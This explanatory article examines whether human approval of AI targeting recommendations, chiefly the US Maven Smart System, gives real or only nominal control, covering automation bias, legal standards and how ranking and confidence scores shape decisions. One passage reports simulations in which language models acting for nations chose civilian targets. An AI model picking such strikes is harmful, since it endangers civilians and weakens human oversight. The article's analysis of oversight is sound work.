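# Nominal and real human control in AI-supported military command centres

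## What do people decide in an AI-supported command centre?

A military command centre is where a commander and staff follow a battle and decide what their forces do next. For most of the last century, the staff worked out what was happening by hand, from radio reports, photographs and printouts. Software now does much of this work in many command centres. It also suggests, for example, that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher, or that one aircraft could reach it sooner than another. Such software, usually called a decision-support system, sorts information and recommends targets or actions to people who are formally free to accept or reject them.

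It is less clear how much control this freedom gives in practice. An officer with full authority over a strike may still lack the information, time, skill or freedom to change a wrong outcome, in which case their control is nominal. Control is real only if someone can recognise a wrong recommendation and stop or change it, and does so often enough to matter. To judge which kind an armed force has, one needs to know what its people decide at each point and what the software has done beforehand.

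The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and which began by applying image recognition to drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as main contractor. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from public demonstrations, company documents and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, brings these sources together.

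### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The footage feeds into the targeting process, which soldiers also call the kill chain. This process consists of finding a possible target, checking it, reviewing it legally, approving it, hitting it and assessing the result. The details differ between units and countries, but we can reconstruct the process fairly well from the published accounts of Maven.

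The software first fuses the drone's video with all other data on the same area, such as satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. A computer-vision model then finds the launcher in the video, classifies it and draws a yellow box round it. Such models normally compute a confidence score for each detection, which estimates how likely the label is to be right. A display can show the score beside the box, or use it only to hide detections that score below a cut-off.

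An analyst makes the first human decision about the launcher, a factual judgment of whether the object really is a launcher, belongs to the enemy and is still there. CSIS describes this validation of machine labels as quick and straightforward, which is convenient but could also be worrying.

If the analyst agrees, the launcher becomes a nomination. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed this step in a public demonstration, and Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes him describing it as "left click, right click, left click". A targeteer, the specialist who builds the case for a strike, must then decide whether hitting the launcher serves the commander's aims, how urgent it is and what kind of damage would put it out of action. Software can also help here by ranking nominations. Large language models, which Palantir added to the platform,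 can look for patterns across thousands of detections, answer an analyst's questions and suggest courses of action. They could also draft the written justification that a lawyer later reads.

In British doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser assesses whether it should, according to an article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks. The legal adviser relies on two results from earlier in the process, a positive identification of the target and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property. The policy adviser's answer may depend on facts that no sensor records. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander whom a force could lawfully kill, but who is in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire.

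Maven also recommends a weapon. Its algorithm ranks the aircraft and other strike assets in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander, or an officer with authority delegated by the commander, approves or refuses the strike and chooses which asset to use. The order goes out through Maven, and analysts then use the drone feed to judge whether the launcher was destroyed.

All this happens on a fairly small set of screens. The main screen is a map with symbols for friendly forces and targets, from which a user can open live video with its yellow boxes. Nominations wait in a queue called the target board. Its columns are labelled deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete, according to Flecto, a website that summarises the official demonstration and is the only source for this detail. Another panel shows the ranked options for a strike, and a digital workflow sends the request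 for approval up the chain of command. Maven adjusts the display and the data to each user's role and clearance, so the analyst and the commander may see different things. The analyst has the video frames, while a commander approving the fortieth request of the day may have a symbol, a label and a list of options.

### The operations room of a warship

In a warship's operations room, the same work takes minutes or less. Radars and other receivers pick up aircraft, ships and missiles, and the combat system merges their signals into tracks, each shown as a symbol with a course, a speed and a probable identity. Operators try to confirm that identity, for instance by checking an aircraft's transponder signal or calling it on the radio. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, then decides whether to fire.

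In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own judgment. The crew had real control over the outcome, at least in the sense that they overrode the machine, but their decision was wrong.

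Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. It can persist after people have seen evidence that the machine does better.

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People may follow its wrong advice, as when an analyst believes software that has marked a harmless lorry as a threat. They may also miss what it did not flag, as when nobody checks the unmarked parts of an image.

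People reviewing AI recommendations can accept wrong ones or reject correct ones. Researchers have run experiments on both errors, but few with soldiers. A reviewer who tries hard to avoid one error can easily start making the other, so a high rate of rejected recommendations does not prove good judgment.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Automated air defences on warships can go beyond decision support. War on the Rocks notes that they can complete an engagement without human intervention, although only within narrow limits that a person has set in advance.

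In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by the operator's role. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets with no further human action. A decision-support system is designed to leave people the power to accept, revise or reject its advice. By this distinction, Maven is a decision-support system.

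A related distinction is whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves the action, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that the person on the loop may have only limited time to veto the action. If the officer responsible for the launcher is distracted for five minutes, the launcher will wait if the officer is in the loop but fire if the officer is on the loop.

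These categories establish who has to act before a weapon is released, but indicate little about how much thought goes into the act. Bode distinguishes between decision support that describes a situation, predicts how it will develop and prescribes what to do. A fused map is descriptive, while a ranked list of weapons is prescriptive. With a prescriptive tool, a good part of the decision has been worked out before the reviewer begins. One officer told Manson that he accepted Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reads this as a sign that the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting is shrinking. That seems right as a description of the work, even though the legal category has not changed.

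### Why armed forces want these systems

The oldest motive for using AI is that armed forces collect far more data than they can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that nobody watched. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has said that staffs spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley describes people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, and a target such as a launcher can drive away in that time.

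Armed forces also turn to AI because of staff shortages and rivalry. Bode mentions Japan and Britain among the countries whose forces struggle to recruit and hope that AI will ease the shortage. Commanders also expect their adversaries to automate whether or not their own forces do.

Some supporters also expect fewer mistakes. On one early raid, a Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people who promise to save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks her complaint is too strong, because software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but he calls the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, since more efficient targeting may lead to more strikes.

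A staff that saves hours on gathering data can use them to check each target for longer or to process more targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This average doesn't show how long any one decision took, because many teams work at once and staffs prepare some targets well ahead. Still, the tenfold rise in strikes suggests that much of the saved time went into processing more targets.

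Language models have the same effect. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency is a comparison of staff numbers in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco wrote that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

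Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps had refined Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Probasco set out to explain how the Army and its contractors built the system, and she does not define "performance", which could mean targets handled per hour or minutes from detection to firing. She gives no number of wrong targets for either cell and nothing on civilian harm, which an exercise against practice targets could hardly reveal. The two staff figures may not be comparable, because one is the size of a cell and the other seems to include everyone who supported it.

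Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but her comparison shows a hundredfold cut in the number of people. The comparison is decent evidence that a small team with good software can process targets as fast as a large organisation once did. It does not show whether the small team catches as many errors, and a team of 20 has fewer people to spare for checking.

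Accuracy figures are scarcer. The Kyiv Independent, citing a February 2024 Bloomberg report, wrote that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, dropping to 30 percent in snow. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, but it gives no newer accuracy figure. The 60 percent figure therefore describes the system as it was in early 2024 or before, and is not a reliable measure of the accuracy of the software in use over Iran.

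Earlier figures appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80 percent for the first drone-video algorithm a week into its combat trials, while Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true. If a model draws 200 boxes in a scene with 100 vehicles, and 80 of the boxes mark real vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. A reviewer needs both percentages for that day's weather and terrain to judge how far to trust a yellow box.

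### How far Maven has spread

Maven had its first large wartime test in 2022, when the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian targets for Ukraine. The corps gave Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. In May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. At the same conference, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That total does not show how many of them were the right targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab on the war's first day.

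By the autumn of 2026 every American armed service used Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October. Not all of these users choose targets. The Marines also file their routine situation reports through Maven, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. The number of people who review or approve strikes must be well below 100,000, but the Pentagon's user total does not show how far below.

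Allies have followed. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, which means it is cleared for exercises, missions and other activities on classified networks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November, according to UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026). Germany has declined to buy Maven for now, amid European unease about depending on American suppliers. CNA's *Germany's Helsing to unveil AI-based military software as a rival to Palantir* reports that Germany plans to field its own AI-powered system from 2027.

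## What separates real control from nominal control?

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She said that in many cases the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

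An approval shows who had the authority to decide, but not whether that person would have rejected a bad recommendation. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers have argued for over a decade about what else control requires. Most of them were discussing autonomous weapons, but much of their vocabulary also applies to decision support.

### From "meaningful" to "nominal"

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered diplomacy in 2014 through a briefing paper that Article 36, a British campaign group, wrote for a UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons. According to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), the paper held that existing law and practice already assume human control over "when, where and how weapons are used" and over their effects, an assumption that autonomous weapons could weaken.

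States have never agreed on a definition, so other organisations have offered their own. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four from 2014 to 2017. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, set the strictest standard. It required commanders to be fully aware of the target area, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to abort quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether a strike is lawful, and proper testing and training. It left out the power to intervene. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both included that power and wanted the technology to be predictable.

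DiNapoli thinks requiring a power to intervene is too strict, because many states already use defensive weapons that act faster than a person can. He proposes that control is meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. This is easier to apply to a command centre, but "shape" could mean anything from removing a target from the list to adjusting a setting. DiNapoli sees this vagueness as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which courts defined case by case. The comparison is weak, because courts decide negligence cases in public. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, so there are few public cases from which to develop a standard.

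"Nominal human control" is a newer phrase from the same UN talks. Boardman and McNeish's paper for NATO's research organisation, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, uses it for an arrangement that includes a person mainly to satisfy policy or to serve as a "moral crumple zone". The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the latter term. An operator with little real influence can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

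Boardman and McNeish draw on a 2017 NATO paper that defined control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices" to influence AI-based systems for the best operational outcome. A NATO research group later extended the definition to include preventing undesired effects, whether immediate or future. The broader definition suits a reviewer better, since much of a reviewer's work is stopping strikes that shouldn't happen.

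The NATO researchers also split control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A person needs freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour and time to do so. The person must also understand the situation, understand the system and be able to predict what the system will do. The researchers then turned these dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand, decide and act, with the brackets marking a value that each project must fill in. A warship and a planning staff need different values, but this leaves open the hardest question, which is how much time is enough.

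A human can be in the loop without having real control. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. Similarly, an officer who approves a strike through Maven is in the loop for the strike, but may have had no part in ranking that target above forty others.

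### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known theoretical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from a single mind to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

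One proposed condition for real control, called tracking, is that the system as a whole must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy missile launchers to protect a city, but would hold fire if civilians were nearby. If a crowd gathers beside a launcher, the software and staff together track the commander's reasons only if the strike stops or changes. Tracking fails if the software weighs only distance, fuel and time to strike and nobody looks at the crowd, even though the commander has approved the strike.

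The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. In an example from DiNapoli, a commander sends a drone after a man of 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men in the area fitted the description, the responsibility lies mainly with the people who chose that description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the responsibility may lie with those who designed and tested the drone.

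A system can meet one condition without the other. Good engineers might build software that holds fire near crowds, while no officer who uses it understands how or when it does so. An officer may also know exactly where the software fails and approve its output anyway because the queue is long. Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike, and the account sets no standard for how responsive a system has to be. It is therefore more useful for explaining the purpose of control than for judging whether a particular reviewer has it.

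### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time and competence to recognise a wrong recommendation, and also needs an alternative course of action and the freedom to take it in order to stop one. For example, the yellow box on the drone video might be labelled as a missile launcher but drawn round a timber lorry.

The reviewer needs information that would look different if the system's label were wrong. A commander who sees only a symbol and the word "launcher" would see the same screen if the object were a lorry, so careful thought could not reveal the mistake. The reviewer also needs information about the system itself, for instance that it does badly in snow.

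Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that software which generates finished target profiles strips away the context that gives data its meaning, reducing human approval to a "nominal input". In her view, software that only displays what the sensors gathered leaves people room to judge for themselves. She goes too far in treating the loss of context as built in, because an analyst who can open the video and reports behind a nomination can recover at least some of it. But when a reviewer can see only the profile, approval is nominal, as she argues.

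Some relevant facts may not appear in any data feed. The September hearing opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004, where two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. The American squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The two men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A target profile could have recorded the men, the car and the gunfire correctly and still led to the wrong conclusion.

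Reviewers can use information only if they have time to take it in. If comparing the video with last week's satellite image takes three minutes and the staff expects an answer in one, the reviewer cannot finish the comparison. Mysyshyn said that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation before it did harm. The time needed varies by target. A tank in an open field may take seconds to assess. A person who appears to be a civilian may take longer, because civilians lose legal protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and the reviewer has to establish what that person is doing now.

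There is more disagreement about how much competence a reviewer needs. DiNapoli compares the operator of an AI system to a mortarman, who can use the weapon well without knowing Newtonian physics. But he argues that somebody must understand how the system works. In his example, an analyst must list ten priority targets and writes a careful prompt for an AI platform. If the platform's developers don't understand how it produces the list, he says, her control is an illusion.

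This seems to rule out most modern AI, whose inner workings even its developers only partly understand. DiNapoli replies that thorough testing can also provide understanding, just as Kepler could describe how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. But testing is a less reliable guide in war than in astronomy, because an enemy changes its camouflage while planets keep to their orbits. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce very different outputs. A competent reviewer therefore needs to know the conditions under which the system was tested and notice when the battlefield no longer resembles them.

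A reviewer who suspects that the nominated target is just a lorry also needs a usable alternative to striking it, such as sending the drone round again, waiting, or returning the nomination to the analysts. A screen that lists three aircraft and three strike times lets the reviewer choose only how and when to strike. If the only other option is to close the window and lose the target, many reviewers will choose a strike.

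Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse without penalty. An officer may be fairly sure that the target is a lorry and still approve it, because the last refusal led to an unpleasant conversation about the daily total. None of the six NATO dimensions covers this, probably because engineers can't build it into a screen. Boardman and McNeish do, however, call for an organisational culture in which people can report mistakes. Reviewers should still have to give reasons, but it is dangerous to require a written explanation for refusals and only a click for approvals.

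Control becomes nominal if any one of these conditions is missing. But the NATO definition describes only an ability, so a reviewer who meets every condition may still press "accept" without looking.

### Would a wrong recommendation have been stopped?

A counterfactual test covers both the reviewer's ability to change the outcome and the use of that ability. The test is whether the outcome would have differed if the recommendation had been wrong, given the same reviewer, screen, hour and workload. The outcome is what the force does, so an objection in the log doesn't count if the force fires the missile anyway. The error must be one that somebody could have discovered at the time, because no reviewer can be held responsible for facts that nobody could have known.

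The test of real control is whether, over many decisions, a reviewer stops most of the wrong recommendations and a far smaller share of the right ones. Both shares matter because a reviewer who refuses everything will stop every wrong strike, but also every justified one.

If a system makes 200 correct recommendations and a reviewer approves them all, the record looks the same whether the reviewer is a careful expert or someone who never looked at the screen. Only the expert has real control, because only the expert would have caught a wrong recommendation. This difference matters because nobody can know in advance that the system will always be right, and a model that is reliable in summer may fail in the first snow. To tell the two reviewers apart, an examiner would have to insert a planted error, which is a recommendation the examiner already knows is wrong.

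A reviewer who rejects recommendations at random fails the test of real control, because a recommendation's chance of being stopped doesn't depend on whether it is wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 100 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects one in five by chance. On average, this stops 2 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones, or 20 percent of each. The record looks better because the log shows 20 refusals, and the unit could present the two genuine errors among them as proof of vigilance.

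Suppose an officer signs a list of 50 targets as a bundle after checking five at random. If one target on the list is wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that it is among the five. If five are wrong, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 42 percent. Finding one only helps, however, if the officer can then send the whole list back. Control over a bundle can still be real if analysts examined each target beforehand and could remove it. In that case, most of the control lies with the analysts, and the officer's signature is little evidence of it.

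The hardest case is a commander who does not approve each target but sets rules beforehand, for example by allowing strikes on certain vehicles within a certain area until nightfall. Control must then be judged by whether the rules would have excluded a wrong target or someone would have halted the operation in time. A rule against strikes near hospitals can prevent an error that the commander foresaw, but it would not protect a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and returned to civilian service by the afternoon, an example from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. The same rules can give a commander real control over strikes on tanks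 but only nominal control over strikes on buses.

### What law and policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the legal duty that bears most directly on a reviewer. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The duty predates this software, but it falls on people whatever tools they use, so it also applies to an officer working from a ranked list.

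The article sets no minimum time or standard of evidence. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a crew under missile attack can do less than a staff planning for the next day. It is harder to say what the article requires when a force causes its own shortage of time, for example by choosing to process 1,000 targets in a day when it could have chosen fewer. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

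American policy on autonomy largely leaves out decision support. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. But it expressly exempts systems that are not weapons, so it covers a missile but not the software that suggested the target. DiNapoli concludes that target-nomination software has no public rules of this kind unless it forms part of a weapon. The directive dates from 2023, and Military Times still cited that version in its report on the September 2026 hearing.

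Michael Meier, a senior US Army adviser on the law of war, uses three tools from a 2020 Army demonstration to show how wide the gap is. One compiled data from many sources, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. Together they cover much of the targeting process, yet the directive governs none of them. They would probably also fall outside the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons.

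The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, is broader but weaker, since it is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias.

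UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, have produced more detailed language. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible. It also called for understandable interfaces, training and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft applied only to autonomous weapons, not to platforms such as Maven, although automation bias is at least as much a problem for someone who approves a machine's suggestions all day.

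The experts revised the text until the last evening. "Context-appropriate" had already replaced "meaningful", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event for 1 September 2026 with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the drafters to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the final day, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment" and said that these words set no new legal standard. That word order leaves room to argue that the control need not be human.

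The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted", according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is less clear whether the line on automation bias was kept. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias kept in the draft of 3 September but did not say which kind of bias.

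The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even a binding instrument would probably leave out decision support, because the experts' mandate concerns autonomous weapons.

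Some witnesses at the September hearing proposed the more modest step of keeping records. The Pentagon has to report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but it does not have to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. The department may struggle to do this. In May 2026 its inspector general found that its civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

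## How can decisions shift to the algorithm while people still approve them?

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote on X that people would always have the last word on whether and when to fire at a target. He added, in remarks quoted by CSET, the Georgetown centre behind Probasco's brief, that AI can turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. These claims can both be true, but staffs spent many of those hours working out what needed a final decision, and software now does much of that work.

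An article on E-International Relations (2022) compares a military decision to a recipe, where swapping nutmeg for chilli powder changes the dish no matter who eats it. Staffs shaped commanders' choices in this way long before AI. American planners mark "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to have to choose, and usually list the courses of action for each one in advance. A commander in the middle of a battle may therefore choose from a list that somebody else wrote. When staffs use decision-support software, the software generates part of that list.

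Decisions can shift to the algorithm in at least six ways while people still approve them. The software selects what reviewers see, ranks it, scores it and summarises it. The same evidence may also appear on several screens, and reviewers may receive so many recommendations that they have little time for each. Armed forces and their suppliers have publicly described many of these features but have published very little on how they affect reviewers' judgment, so we have to infer much of that.

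### What never reaches the screen

CSIS presents Maven's yellow boxes as a way to focus analysts' attention where it matters most. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises its Lattice command software in similar terms, promising to get "the right data to the right persons at the right time" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*).

An analyst can reject a yellow box that the software has drawn round the wrong object, but has no box to prompt a check of an object the software missed. If a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles and the software draws boxes round 50, the analyst will probably study those 50 and miss a launcher among the other 950.

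The software may also leave out evidence that would have cleared a target, which is the more dangerous omission for civilians. Ten minutes before the software labelled the timber lorry as a missile launcher, another camera filmed a crane loading logs onto it. The software gave that footage a low priority and never attached it to the nomination, and the analyst sees a file that looks complete.

Someone also has to set the score below which the system hides detections from the display. An engineer may have done this months before the war. That choice affects every later review, but the approval for a strike carries only the name of the officer who gave it.

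Selection is a well-documented feature of military systems, but nobody has published how often it hides something important. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that the developers then improved it. Users can therefore catch some faults in selection, but a single clip missing from a file is much harder to notice.

### Ranking and defaults

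The system also ranks the items that reach the screen. Maven ranks aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. The third aircraft on the list might carry a smaller bomb that would do less damage to nearby houses, but need nine more minutes to arrive. The commander could still choose it, but would have to think of a reason that the ranking left out and then defend the delay.

A default has a stronger effect than a ranking because it applies when the reviewer does nothing. If the screen opens with the first aircraft already selected, the reviewer can accept it with one click but needs several to change it. The published descriptions of Maven show that it ranks options but not that it preselects one, so the effect of defaults in targeting remains an inference.

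Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a similar process in civilian life. When an institution uses AI to turn need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, it has settled part of the decision before anyone decides. Ji's argument is philosophical, not experimental, and concerns careers and welfare, but it carries over fairly easily to military targeting. A list that ranks targets by "priority" reflects somebody's view of what the war is for, and a reviewer who checks only whether each target is real never examines that view.

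The effect is larger when software proposes whole courses of action. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) separates systems that gather and display battlefield data, such as the US Army's TITAN ground stations, from systems that suggest what to do. He puts Maven in the second group, along with Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operational plans.

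Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played the countries involved and chose their military actions. All three models he tested sometimes picked civilian targets. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Google's Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These were older, general-purpose models acting for nations, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a military planning tool would suggest an unlawful strike. The gap between the models is more relevant, because two headquarters with the same data and equally careful commanders could receive different options if their suppliers used different models.

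Maven's users may face such a change. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language-model features, but that in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir maintains that its software works with many models. Even if it does, the replacement may not suggest the same courses of action.

### What a 94 percent score means

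Each recommendation may also carry a confidence score, which reviewers can easily misread. Suppose an air-defence system watches 10,000 tracks, of which 1 percent are hostile. It detects 94 percent of the hostile tracks but also wrongly flags 6 percent of the rest. Only 94 of its 688 alerts, about 14 percent, would be right, but an officer might reasonably call the system "94 percent accurate" and expect nearly every alert to be right.

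The counts give a different answer:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 94 | 594 | 688 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,306 | 9,312 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 688 alerts, about 14 percent, are correct. The system wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless tracks, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1, so false alerts outnumber true ones by about six to one. Statisticians call the hostile share of all tracks the base rate.

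Unlike the detection rate, which is the share of hostile tracks that the system flags, a calibrated score measures how likely an alert is to be right. Among all alerts with a calibrated score of 94 percent, 94 percent turn out to be hostile. If all 688 alerts had that score, about 647 of them would be hostile, which is impossible here because there are only 100 hostile tracks.

A score that is calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in the field. If the developers tested this system on 5,000 hostile and 5,000 harmless tracks, it would have flagged 4,700 of the first group and 300 of the second. 94 percent of its alerts would have been right, so a label of "94 percent" on each would have been accurate. When the system is used where only 1 percent of tracks are hostile, only about 14 percent of its alerts are right, but the number on the screen stays at 94 unless someone adjusts it. To adjust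 it, the staff need to know roughly how common hostile tracks are that week, which is often one of the things they are trying to find out.

The misreading can cause both kinds of error. A reviewer who takes 94 percent as the chance that an alert is correct may approve hundreds of false ones. Another, who has seen six in seven alerts turn out to be false, may start dismissing them unread, including some of the 94 that are correct.

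Raising the cut-off makes a larger share of alerts correct, but the system misses more hostile tracks. A stricter setting might flag 70 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of harmless ones. The reviewer would then get 169 alerts, of which 41 percent would be right, but 30 hostile tracks would trigger no alert, compared with 6 before. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A commander should make that judgement, but a technician may end up making it when choosing the setting.

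Even if a detector's scores are perfectly calibrated, a 94 percent chance that an object is a launcher isn't a 94 percent chance that striking it is lawful or sensible. The arithmetic applies to any detector, but public accounts of Maven don't establish whether its users see scores or whether anyone recalibrates them for each theatre, so the claim that scores mislead Maven's reviewers is an inference.

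### Summaries written by a language model

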